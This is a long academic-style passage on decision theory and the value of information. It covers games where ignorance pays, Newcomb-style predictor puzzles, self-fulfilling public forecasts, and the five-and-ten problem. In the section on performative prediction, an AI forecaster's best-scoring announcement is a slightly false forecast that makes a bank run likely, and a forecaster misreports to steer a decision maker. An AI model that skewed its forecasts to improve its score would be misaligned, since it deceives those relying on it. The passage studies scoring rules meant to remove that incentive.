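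In a *zero-sum* game, where whatever one player wins the other loses, information that only one player receives cannot hurt her, even if her opponent knows she has it. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example with two states, which I will treat as equally likely.

 

Two players each choose the first or second of two options, and states 1 and 2 are equally likely. In state 1, Player 1 wins 1 if both choose the first option, and otherwise nothing. In state 2, she wins 1 if their choices match, and otherwise nothing. If neither player knows the state, she can guarantee an average of at most 1/3. If only she knows it, she can choose the first option in state 1 and the second in state 2, and she will win half the time whatever Player 2 does. If both know it, Player 2 can make sure that she wins nothing in state 1,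 and her average is 1/4, which is lower than when neither knows.

In the equilibrium of a zero-sum game, a player gets exactly what she can guarantee against any opponent. Learning more cannot lower that guarantee, because she can still use her old strategy and it works whatever her opponent does, so Savage's argument still holds. In Osborne's game, the ignorant Player 2 could guarantee herself only 2ε. The rest of her payoff of 2 depended on Player 1 choosing B. Knowing the state raised her guarantee to 3ε, but it also gave Player 1 a reason to stop choosing B.

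Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that theorists usually compare the equilibrium of a game in which a player is ignorant with the equilibrium of a different game in which she is informed. He argues that both situations should instead be parts of one larger game. If she then learns more while everyone else's information stays the same, she cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The secret look in the duopoly fits this result, since the rival has no new information to respond to. The result does not apply to a follower whose rival knows that she is looking, and she still earns 9.

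Shared information is also safe when the players want the same thing, as when two friends trying to find each other in a city get a better map. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) prove in *Positive value of information in games* that if one outcome of the better-informed game is best for every player, that outcome is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more.

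### Do people choose to stay ignorant?

The bargaining experiment in which people avoided information in public and sought it in private also measured what those choices earned them. In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen to divide 100 points in pairs. Participants played 15 rounds, keeping the same role but changing partners at random. Besides the public and private versions, the experiment had a third, in which the second mover waited until the first mover had made his demand before choosing whether to look at it, and a fourth, in which she always saw it.

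In the first round, fewer than 40 per cent of second movers chose to avoid information in public, but the share then rose steadily. They seem to have learned partly from experience, since those who had earned more by avoiding information were more likely to avoid it again.

| Second mover's choice | First mover's average demand | Second mover's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Public, did not look | 49.6 | 46.3 |
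| Public, looked | 63.3 | 31.2 |
| Private, did not look | 59.9 | 21.4 |
| Private, looked | 59.9 | 33.7 |

The pattern is close to that of the duopoly. Ignorance helped second movers when the first mover knew about it, but was their worst choice when he did not. The earnings measure this effect imperfectly, because participants decided for themselves whether to look, and those who looked in public did so mostly in the early rounds. However, second movers who were always shown the demand, with no choice, earned only 34.6 points.

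Looking did much less harm than the theory predicts. In theory, a first mover who knows the second mover will see his demand should ask for 99 or 100 points, since she would rather have one point than nothing. In practice, many second movers preferred nothing to a bad deal. In the version where they always saw the demand, about 22 per cent asked for more than the remaining 35 points when the first mover demanded 65, and 70 per cent asked for more than the remaining 20 when he demanded 80. So many bargains failed that first movers in the public version earned almost the same whether the second mover looked (45.9 points) or not (46.1).

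The value of ignorance may be harder to see in more complicated settings. Poulsen and Roos contrast their results with a duopoly experiment by Fonseca, Müller and Normann, in which many participants waited to see their rival's output even though they would have done better to produce at once. One explanation is that a bargainer only has to learn that looking leads the other player to demand a lot, while a producer must also learn how outputs affect profits.

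### Learning from a rival who knows more

Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, study how far a player who starts out ignorant can catch up by watching her opponent over many rounds. Their benchmark is a player's *Stackelberg value*, the most she could earn by committing first and letting the other player make a best response. In the duopoly it is 18.

In their model, chance picks a game from a known set, and two players play it repeatedly. One player knows which game it is. The other gets a hint, which reveals the game with some probability and is otherwise a random draw. Each player chooses an algorithm, a rule for what to do after every possible history, so an equilibrium is a pair of algorithms.

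The fully informed player can always reach his Stackelberg value in some equilibrium. He plays the leader's strategy in every round, while his opponent uses a learning algorithm that gradually settles on the best response. But whenever the less informed player's hint is less than perfectly reliable, there are games in which no equilibrium gives her an average payoff equal to her Stackelberg value.

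The proof uses two equally likely games. Her payoffs are the same in both, so she can tell the games apart only by her hint and her opponent's behaviour. As leader, she would want a different outcome in each game, but in both games her opponent prefers the outcome she would want in the first. So if she is going to act on what his behaviour reveals, he should play the second game as though it were the first.

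Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the uninformed player can sometimes work out which game she is playing and still get less than her Stackelberg value. Any algorithm that used this knowledge to get her that value would have given her opponent a reason to hide the game from her. If she could learn the game from an outside source that became more accurate over time, she could reach her Stackelberg value, because her opponent would have no control over what she learned. Much of the earlier research concluded that an uninformed player can always catch up, but it typically assumed that the opponent did not plan ahead in this way.

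These results show a limit on the benefits of knowledge more than a harm, because a player can fall short of the Stackelberg value without being worse off for having learned something. The better-informed player also does not always win. If neither player is certain of the game at the start, the one with the poorer hint can overtake the other. In one example, the player with the poorer hint has a choice that earns her between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so she can identify the game after one round. Her opponent's payoffs are the same in both games, so he cannot use them to work out which game is being played.

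## When someone has predicted what you will do

A player in a game works out what her opponent will do from his incentives. A predictor may have better evidence, such as a brain scan or a copy of the program that makes the choice. When a predictor is involved, agents who follow evidential decision theory and those who follow causal decision theory will both sometimes pay to stay ignorant, though not always in the same cases.

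### Looking into the opaque box

Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor knew this and allowed for it. An agent who follows EDT and does not look takes one box, and expects $990,000 if the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she looks, she will see either a million dollars or an empty box. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the contents, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way, so she takes both. The predictor will probably have foreseen this, so she expects only $11,000 if she looks, the same as if she took both boxes unseen. She should therefore refuse to look, and be willing to pay up to $979,000 to have the box sealed.

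According to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the source of this case, Good's proof fails because the box is probably full if the agent takes it without looking and probably empty if she looks. Overlooking this would be an expensive mistake. Since she expects to take just that box without looking, she thinks it is 99 per cent likely to be full. If she used that figure to value looking, she would get 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000 and conclude that looking would gain her $1,000.

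Once the predictor has filled the boxes, looking does not change what is in them. An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she has nothing to gain or lose by looking. She will probably leave with $1,000 either way.

The philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him about EDT but deny that Newcomb's problem shows it, because theories that give no ostrich-like advice also recommend taking one box. It is also hard to call the agent who keeps the opaque box shut foolish, since she tends to end up rich. EDT looks worse when managing the news costs money.

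### The termite letter

Soares and Levinstein (2017) discuss such a case, called *XOR blackmail*, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. XOR is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both". A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is greedy but known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him if she got a certain letter.

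The letter opens, "I know whether or not you have termites". The predictor then says he sent it if and only if exactly one of two claims is true. The first is that "the rumor is false, and you are going to pay me $1,000" when the letter arrives, and the second is that "the rumor is true, and you will not pay me".

An agent who follows EDT reads the letter and considers what each choice would imply. If she pays, the letter implies that she has no termites, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, the letter implies that she has termites, and she loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

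Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 1 per cent of houses have termites, and that the predictor never makes a mistake.

| The homeowner | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays if she gets the letter | the letter comes, and she loses $1,000 | no letter comes, and she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| refuses to pay | no letter comes, and she loses nothing | the letter comes, and she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |
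| burns her post unread | she loses nothing | she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

A homeowner who pays gets the letter only when her house has no termites. The letter gives her true and welcome news, but she is no less likely to have termites than a neighbour who refuses to pay. Before any letter arrives, she can see that reading it would cost her $990 on average, so under EDT she should pay someone up to $990 to burn it unread. Under EDT, burning the letter is better than reading it and refusing to pay, because only the refusal is evidence of termites.

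The predictor does not have to be perfect. If he is wrong 1 per cent of the time, a homeowner who gets the letter and refuses to pay should think she has an even chance of termites. Her expected loss is then $500,000, compared with about $1,100 if she pays.

In some other puzzles, defenders of EDT can reply that an agent who knows her own inclinations has already learned whatever her act would reveal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that this does not help the homeowner. Even if she knows she will pay, she still has to suppose that she has termites when she considers refusing. She avoids this only if she is already certain that she will not pay. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to calling the case "blackmail", since people don't normally use the word this way. The predictor didn't put the termites there and does not threaten to do anything.

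### The Adversarial Offer

An agent who follows CDT refuses to pay for the letter, because paying would not get rid of any termites. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes another way to take such an agent's money, the *Adversarial Offer*. A buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time, and he has no random device that she cannot predict.

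1. If the seller expected him to buy the first box, the second contains $3. If she expected him to buy the second, the first contains $3. If she expected him to buy neither, both do.
2. At least one box therefore contains money, so he must think that at least one of them has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing it.
3. Under CDT, his choice cannot change what is in the boxes. He values the more promising box at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 or more, and buys it.
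4. The seller foresees his purchase 75 per cent of the time, so the box he buys contains money only 25 per cent of the time. On average he gets 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25.

The buyer can follow step 4 too, so as soon as he has paid, he thinks his box is probably empty and wishes he had bought the other. An agent who follows EDT buys neither box, because buying one would be evidence that it is empty.

In the second scenario, the seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, so he treats Tuesday's purchase as he would a stranger's. He expects it to lose 25 cents, so he pays 20 cents to avoid it. He loses that money for certain, though he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that he would also pay if he followed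 EDT on Monday and knew that he would switch to CDT on Tuesday.

Yudkowsky has remarked that agents who follow CDT will pay not to know all sorts of things, and gives the example of being told about an Adversarial Offer. If the buyer could learn about the boxes only by opening an email, he should pay up to 25 cents to have the email deleted. One might object that Good's theorem does not apply here, because the email gives him a new option as well as information.

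The objection does not apply to another case in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, where the options stay the same. An agent can take a black box or a white one, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already predicted whether she will look. If he predicted that she would, he put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If he predicted that she would not, he put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. She thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

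If she does not look out the window, she will take the white box, which under CDT is worth 0.5 × 2 = $1 to her now. If she looks, she will realize that the predictor probably expected her to look, and she will take the black box, which is worth only 0.5 × 1 = $0.50 by her present probabilities. So she should pay up to 50 cents to avoid looking. Whatever the weather, looking makes her worse off because it changes her mind about what the predictor expected.

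In *Frustration and Delay*, one of two boxes contains $1,000,000. A brain scan has predicted which box the agent will end up taking, and the money is in the other one. She can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between the same boxes in five minutes. Waiting changes neither the contents nor her eventual choice. Under CDT, an agent choosing now takes the contents of the boxes as fixed and asks which box is the better bet, but she treats a later choice as one more event to forecast.

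If the scan is 99 per cent reliable, she values waiting at 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000, because she expects her later self to pick the empty box. But one of the boxes must seem at least 50 per cent likely to hold the million, so taking that box now seems worth $500,000 or more. Under CDT, she should therefore turn down the free $1,000. This case involves no ignorance, but the same difference explains why the buyer pays on Monday to avoid a purchase he will want to make on Tuesday.

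### Letting an act depend on an answer

Ahmed and Salow (2017), in *Don't look now*, reject Good's theorem as a general rule and propose a weaker principle to replace it. Their counterexamples involve no predictors and keep Good's assumption that looking does not affect the events that matter.

In the first counterexample, a clock has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, and the agent can read it only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, she can tell from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if she is right, so without looking she should decline both. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she becomes two-thirds confident that the position is even, because two of the three possible positions are even, and she buys the losing bet. If the hand is at an even position, two of the three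 are odd, and she loses by betting on odd. She is therefore certain to lose 60 cents if she looks.

She would avoid the loss if she knew exactly which three positions her glance had left open, because the hand would have to be at the middle one. Ahmed and Salow think it implausible that a glance could teach her anything so exact. A critic might reply that she would still favour the middle position, and Ahmed and Salow accept that looking would help her if she were 80 per cent confident in it. But if she gives each of its neighbours a probability above 25 per cent, they can price the bets so that looking makes her lose. It is debatable whether sight ever works like this, and they claim only that a supposed platitude should not depend on the answer.

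Their second counterexample uses a pair of preferences that the economist Maurice Allais made famous. Many people have both, although together they violate expected utility theory. Most people would rather have a 10 per cent chance of $5 million than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Most would also rather have $1 million for certain than a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.

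Suppose a number drawn from 1 to 100 determines the prizes, and the options in each pair differ only if the number is 11 or less. Someone who learns that it is 11 or less faces the same choice in both pairs, between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. If she prefers one of these, she will go against her original preference in one of the pairs, and in that pair she would rather not have learned anything about the draw.

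Ahmed and Salow advise an agent to make her act depend on the answer to a question whenever she can do so freely, rather than to "look before you leap". She can do this without learning the answer. For example, she might bet through a computer that can detect what a coin is made of, and program it to bet on heads for one metal and tails for another. She could also program it to bet on heads whatever the metal. Because the possible rules include one for each act she could have chosen outright, the best rule is at least as good as the best act. The argument requires only a consistent ranking of the options, so it also applies to people with Allais's preferences.

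This resembles Savage's remark that a person is free to ignore an observation, except that the computer will carry out the rule even if she would later want to change it. Looking for herself is as good as using the computer only if what she sees completely answers some question and she then does what the best rule requires. A glance at the clock does not completely answer any question, and the person with Allais's preferences breaks her best rule once she has the answer.

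The advice also works in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a machine can detect whether the opaque box is full and take boxes according to a rule the agent sets. She can set it to take only the opaque box whether or not it is full, which is worth $990,000, so having the machine does her no harm. She can do slightly better by setting it to take only the opaque box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. If the predictor forecasts only what she would do with a full box, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that this rule is worth 990,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. If she looks for herself instead, she takes both boxes whatever she sees and expects $11,000.

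In the termite case, a homeowner who sets her rule before any letter arrives should choose to refuse to pay, even under EDT, because her average loss at that point is $10,000 if she refuses and $10,990 if she pays. If she could count on keeping to the rule, she would have no reason to burn her mail.

In the Adversarial Offer, the advice is harder to apply. A machine that always bought a box with money in it would make $2 every time, but the buyer cannot have one if the seller's forecasts are right 75 per cent of the time, because the machine would make them all wrong. He could still choose a plan on Monday for both days. Oesterheld and Conitzer find that this would save him the 20 cents, since planning to buy nothing is better than paying to cancel. But the seller has already made her forecast, so under CDT a plan to buy a box looks better still, and he still loses 25 cents on average. He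 would do better with a plan chosen before Sunday, and an updateless buyer would act on such a plan even if he never had the chance to make it.

Ahmed and Salow's proof also assumes that having more rules to choose from does not change how good each one is. This assumption would fail if the predictor left the opaque box empty for anyone who owned the machine. Owning the machine would then be harmful, even if its owner set it to take one box regardless.

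### Replies from defenders

One way to protect both theories is to doubt that such predictors exist. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that none of the real situations proposed so far is a true Newcomb problem. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyzes in detail how a predictor could become accurate enough, and concludes that people could plausibly face such a predictor.

The predictor in these cases can be less accurate than the usual numbers suggest. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows EDT should refuse to look if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In the Adversarial Offer, a seller who predicts even slightly better than chance can adjust the prize so that the offer looks good to the buyer but loses him money on average. Suppose she is right 55 per cent of the time and puts $2.10 in a box instead of $3. After the $1 price, the buyer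 expects to gain at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = $0.05 from the box that seems better to him, but his average result is 0.45 × 2.10 − 1 = −$0.055.

Oesterheld and Conitzer point to an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020, it had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a computer program that uses no randomness, and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

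The buyer might avoid prediction by tossing a coin. If the seller cannot foresee how it will land, the buyer has at least an even chance of buying a box with $3 in it, and makes a profit of 50 cents on average. But under CDT he never strictly prefers to toss the coin. He will consider it only if the two boxes seem equally good, and an extra cent in one of them may be enough to make him choose that box instead. The seller could also watch for a coin toss and empty both boxes if she sees one. Tossing the coin would then seem like a mistake to him, and he would go back to choosing a box himself.

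*Dicing with death* discusses a case by Ahmed that raises a similar problem. Death has predicted whether a traveller will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the predicted city. For a small fee, the traveller can choose by tossing a coin that Death cannot predict, which cuts his risk of dying from nearly 1 to 1/2. CDT seems to advise against paying, because an undecided traveller already thinks that either city offers an even chance of survival. The philosopher James Joyce accepts this advice and replies that the fee would buy only the odds the traveller already believes he has. Even if he is right, this does not explain why anyone should turn down the free $1,000 in *Frustration and Delay*, where waiting leaves the agent with the same two gambles and more money.

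Oesterheld and Conitzer think vague probabilities are a more promising defence. The buyer could consider a range of probabilities for each box and judge a purchase by the worst of them. Each box might well be empty, so he would keep his dollar, and he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But this is the maximin rule that led the football bettor to accept a certain loss of 50 cents after seeing a coin toss, so the buyer would have a new reason to avoid free information.

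Defenders of CDT can also repeat their complaint that such cases reward irrationality. A predictor could give money to people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is a good guide to action. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor responds to what people will do, not to how they decide, so anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever her reasons.

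The complaint is weaker against the Adversarial Offer, whether or not that reply succeeds. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows CDT can say that the predictor had already left the box empty and that she made the best of it. In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer could have walked away at no cost, but he gave his money to someone who had good reason to set up the offer.

Oesterheld and Conitzer are more forgiving when an agent changes her mind because something has happened. An agent who follows CDT should pay to commit herself to taking one box before the predictor studies her, but not afterwards. An agent who follows EDT should pay for the same commitment before she sees inside the box, when making it would be good news about the contents, but not after she has looked. Nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller has already made her forecast when the buyer pays to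 avoid the sale, and he learns nothing new before he would have bought a box.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that an agent who follows their theory never has a reason to avoid information. She chooses as if she were determining the result of her decision procedure everywhere it is used, including in the predictor's model of her. She would take only one box even if she could see the million in it, so looking would not hurt her. Schwarz calls that recommendation insane, since the agent can see that taking both boxes would give her $1,000 more.

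## Learning facts about your own decision

The predictors in Newcomb's problem and the Adversarial Offer act on their forecasts without announcing them. A forecaster who announces what people will do has a further problem, because hearing the forecast may change what they do. The same problem can arise for an agent that works out its own choice before making it.

### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

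Suppose a radio station forecasts how many of 100 drivers will use a bridge, and drivers stay away if they expect a crowd. Let f(x) be the number who come if the station announces x. The forecast is right only if f(x) = x, which makes x a *fixed point* of f. For example, suppose f(x) = 80 − 0.6x. Then only 38 drivers come if the station announces 70, but 50 come if it announces 50.

Some economists and philosophers doubted that a public prediction of a social event could be correct. Grunberg and Modigliani answered them with a mathematical argument in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon did the same in a paper on election polls that year. For a forecast of a single number, the argument has three steps.

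1. The number of drivers cannot be below 0, so f(x) − x is at least 0 when x is 0.
2. The number cannot be above 100, so f(x) − x is at most 0 when x is 100.
3. Suppose f is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. Then f(x) − x must equal zero somewhere between 0 and 100, and the forecast is right at that point.

For several numbers at once, the same conclusion follows from a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

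The argument shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know f, including how far people will believe her. If half the drivers ignored the radio, f would be different, and so would the correct forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) addresses how to compute such forecasts, which the 1954 argument left open. Jordan (1980), however, found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

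Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give an example in which no forecast is correct. Officials order social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 infections is above one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then leads to few infections, and any other forecast leads to many. The 1954 argument does not apply because f jumps at one half. If the officials instead ordered distancing with a probability equal to the forecast, a forecast of one half would be correct, because they would order it half the time.

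Boeken and colleagues solve the problem with a *conditional forecast*: there will be many infections without a distancing order and few with one. Both parts remain true whatever the officials decide. For this to work, the forecast must affect infections only through their decision. If it also frightened people into staying at home, there might be few infections even without an order.

A bank run can have more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors and can survive 5 withdrawals but not 90. If a trusted forecaster announces fewer than 30 withdrawals, only the 5 people who need cash withdraw. If she announces 30 or more, others panic and 90 people withdraw in total. Forecasts of 5 and 90 are therefore both correct, and any other forecast is wrong. By choosing between the two, she decides whether the bank fails without announcing anything false. This differs from choosing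 which existing facts to reveal, because neither number is true until she announces it.

Palacio-Vera explains the difference between the bridge and the bank by distinguishing *hermits*, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from *trackers*, who do the same. Drivers avoiding a crowd are hermits, and depositors in a run are trackers. When everyone is a tracker, a forecast that would have been wrong if kept private may come true if the forecaster announces it and everyone believes her.

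### Paying forecasters to be right

Computer scientists call a forecast *performative* if it affects the outcome it predicts. Some study such forecasts because of a proposal to make powerful AI systems safer by limiting them to answering questions and making predictions. These systems could still influence events through their answers, so it matters what their training rewards.

A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasters so that they do best by announcing the probability they actually believe, as long as they cannot affect the outcome. One such rule penalises them by the square of the gap between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster thinks an event is 70 per cent likely, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 if she announces 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25 if she announces 0.9.

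Now suppose that announcing p makes the true probability f(p). Her expected penalty is then:

(p − f(p))² + f(p) × (1 − f(p))

The first term measures how inaccurate she is. The second measures how uncertain the event is, and it is smallest when the event is almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. A forecaster who can influence the event may therefore accept some inaccuracy to make the event more predictable.

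In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the probability of a bank run. If the newspaper publishes a forecast p, the true probability becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), so the only correct forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 per cent. Under the squared penalty, forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent each have an expected penalty of 0.09, and a forecast of 60 per cent has 0.24. If the system instead announces that a run is certain, the true probability is 94.6 per cent and the expected penalty is only 0.054. No other forecast has a lower expected penalty, even though this one is slightly false and the bank will probably fail.

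Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 per cent were common.

For an event with only two possible outcomes, they show how to design a scoring rule that makes the best forecast as close to correct as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect the event. But the stakes have to vary enormously. The rule might have to offer a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, and only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy. Even with two outcomes, the rule gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the highest or the lowest of several correct forecasts.

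They also consider a forecaster who repeatedly revises her forecast to match the result of the previous one, ignoring her own influence. In the example with 100 depositors, a first forecast of 20 would lead to a second forecast of 5, and a first forecast of 50 would lead to 90. This produces correct forecasts without rewarding the forecaster for choosing between them, but whether the bank survives then depends on which forecast she happened to start with.

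Conditional forecasts can also go wrong when a decision maker uses them to choose between options. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm in which one option succeeds 50 per cent of the time and another 25 per cent. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so a score closer to zero is better. If she is honest, the decision maker takes the first option and she scores −0.69 on average. If she claims that the first option succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the decision maker takes the second, and she scores −0.56 on average because its result is easier to predict.

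Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and score each on how much she outperforms the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable option, because that helps her rivals just as much. If one forecaster makes the better option look worse than it is, another can tell the truth about it, get the decision maker to choose it, and outscore her. The main proofs assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities.

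Boeken and colleagues discuss a different solution, in which the forecaster's reward also rises with the decision maker's utility. This requires putting numbers on that utility, which Hudson notes is often difficult. Both solutions work better when a decision maker chooses from a list of options than when a crowd of depositors each react to the forecast itself. In the 100-depositor example, forecasts of 5 and 90 would both be perfectly accurate, so a score based on accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to choose the forecast that saves the bank.

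*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes removing the forecaster's choice by fixing a rule in advance. Under this rule, the forecaster reports a set of values instead of a single value. It must be the smallest set that contains exactly the results that could follow if people acted on any part of it, or on no forecast at all.

To find this set for the bank, she first works out how many people would withdraw if she gave no forecast. If 5 would, she checks how many would withdraw if she announced 5. The answer is again 5, so she reports 5. If the depositors were already so nervous that 90 would withdraw without a forecast, she would have to report 90. The rule removes her discretion, but it does not help a bank that is already in trouble. It also requires her to know how people would react to many different sets.

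A simpler proposal is to ask the forecaster what would happen if nobody read her answer. Heitzig objects that her answer would describe the wrong situation, because someone will read it. For example, if 20 depositors would withdraw without a forecast, she would answer 20, and her answer would become false once it was public.

### The five-and-ten problem

A forecaster can have the same power over one person as over a crowd. Suppose a reliable forecaster is going to tell you whether you will stay at home or go out this evening, and you will do whichever she predicts. She can then decide how you spend the evening without telling you anything false. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) adds that you have some power too, because you choose how to respond to each forecast. If you always did the opposite of what she predicted, any forecast she told you would be wrong.

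An agent that reasons about itself can end up in a similar position without a forecaster. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the *five-and-ten problem*. A computer program can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it is designed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and a description of how the world will respond to its choice. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it proves one where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

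It seems obvious that the program will take the $10. But if it searches for long enough, it will take the $5.

One reason is that, in standard logic, an if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" is therefore true of any agent that does not take the $10.

The other reason is *Löb's theorem*, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to systems of proof that include ordinary arithmetic. Suppose such a system can prove that, if a statement has a proof, then the statement is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove "if it has a proof, it is true" only about statements that it can prove anyway, which is surprising because the claim sounds like a harmless expression of trust in the system.

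Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that is short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent will find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The first half of P is then true, because an agent that takes the $5 gets $5.
4. The second half is true as well, because the agent does not take the $10.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent knows its own code, so it can prove this by going through steps 1 to 4.
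6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no logical mistake, and P is true once the agent acts on it, so the agent would not find an error by thinking longer. Like the forecast of 90 withdrawals, P is true only because of the response to it.

Löb's theorem rests on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then P is true".

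1. If L has a proof, the system can check it, and so can prove that L has a proof. Together with L, this gives a proof of P.
2. By assumption, the system can prove that P is true if P has a proof. It can therefore prove that P is true if L has a proof.
3. That is what L states, so the system has now proved L.
4. Since L has a proof, it follows from step 2 that P is true, and the system has proved P.

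The same theorem can also help agents. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) applies it to programs that can read each other's code. Suppose each of two programs will cooperate if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that such a proof exists, so both do cooperate, and the circular reasoning benefits them both.

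### Repairs and their costs

The program in the five-and-ten problem takes the $10 unless it finds a particular kind of proof, but a program without this default may also go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds, whether it favours the $5 or the $10. In the simple version of the problem, it takes the $10 because it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value. As the world becomes harder to predict, that proof gets longer while the spurious proof grows little, so the program may find the spurious proof first.

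Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do. An agent that follows EDT needs some uncertainty about this anyway, because the probability of an outcome given an act is 0/0 if the act has a probability of zero. But a little uncertainty does not guarantee sensible expectations. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the path on the left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too, but it would be a mistake to go left for that reason alone.

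The agent could instead learn what its options lead to by sometimes choosing at random, at moments it cannot foresee. Some of those choices will be bad. They may also mislead the agent, because an unexpected act can have different results from a regular one. Suppose an applicant for a security guard job meets an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not foresee a single random theft, so the applicant could find that stealing is profitable. But if he had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would detect it and not hire him.

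*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an adversary could also give the agent a spurious proof. It describes a fix in which the agent is willing to defy any proof about what it will do. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that it will take the $5, and takes the $10 if it finds one. Step 2 of the argument then fails, because if a proof of P made the agent take the $5, the agent could prove that it would take the $5, and it would take the $10 instead. The drawback is that the agent can never prove in advance what it will choose, even when knowing would be useful.

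One could also change the logic. Ordinary theories of knowledge include the principle that whatever a person knows is true. If she can reason about sentences like L, and her knowledge obeys the rules used in the proof of Löb's theorem, it follows that she knows everything, including contradictions. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics with this problem, and proposes two that avoid it. An agent that used either of these two would have to give up at least one principle that most theorists take for granted.

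People have no trouble taking the $10. Someone who imagines taking the $5 may think she would have to be blind to do it, but she still knows she would have less money. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to fail at this choice in practice. They use it to show how hard it is to explain what an agent is doing when it considers an act it knows it will not perform.

### Knowing the consequences in advance

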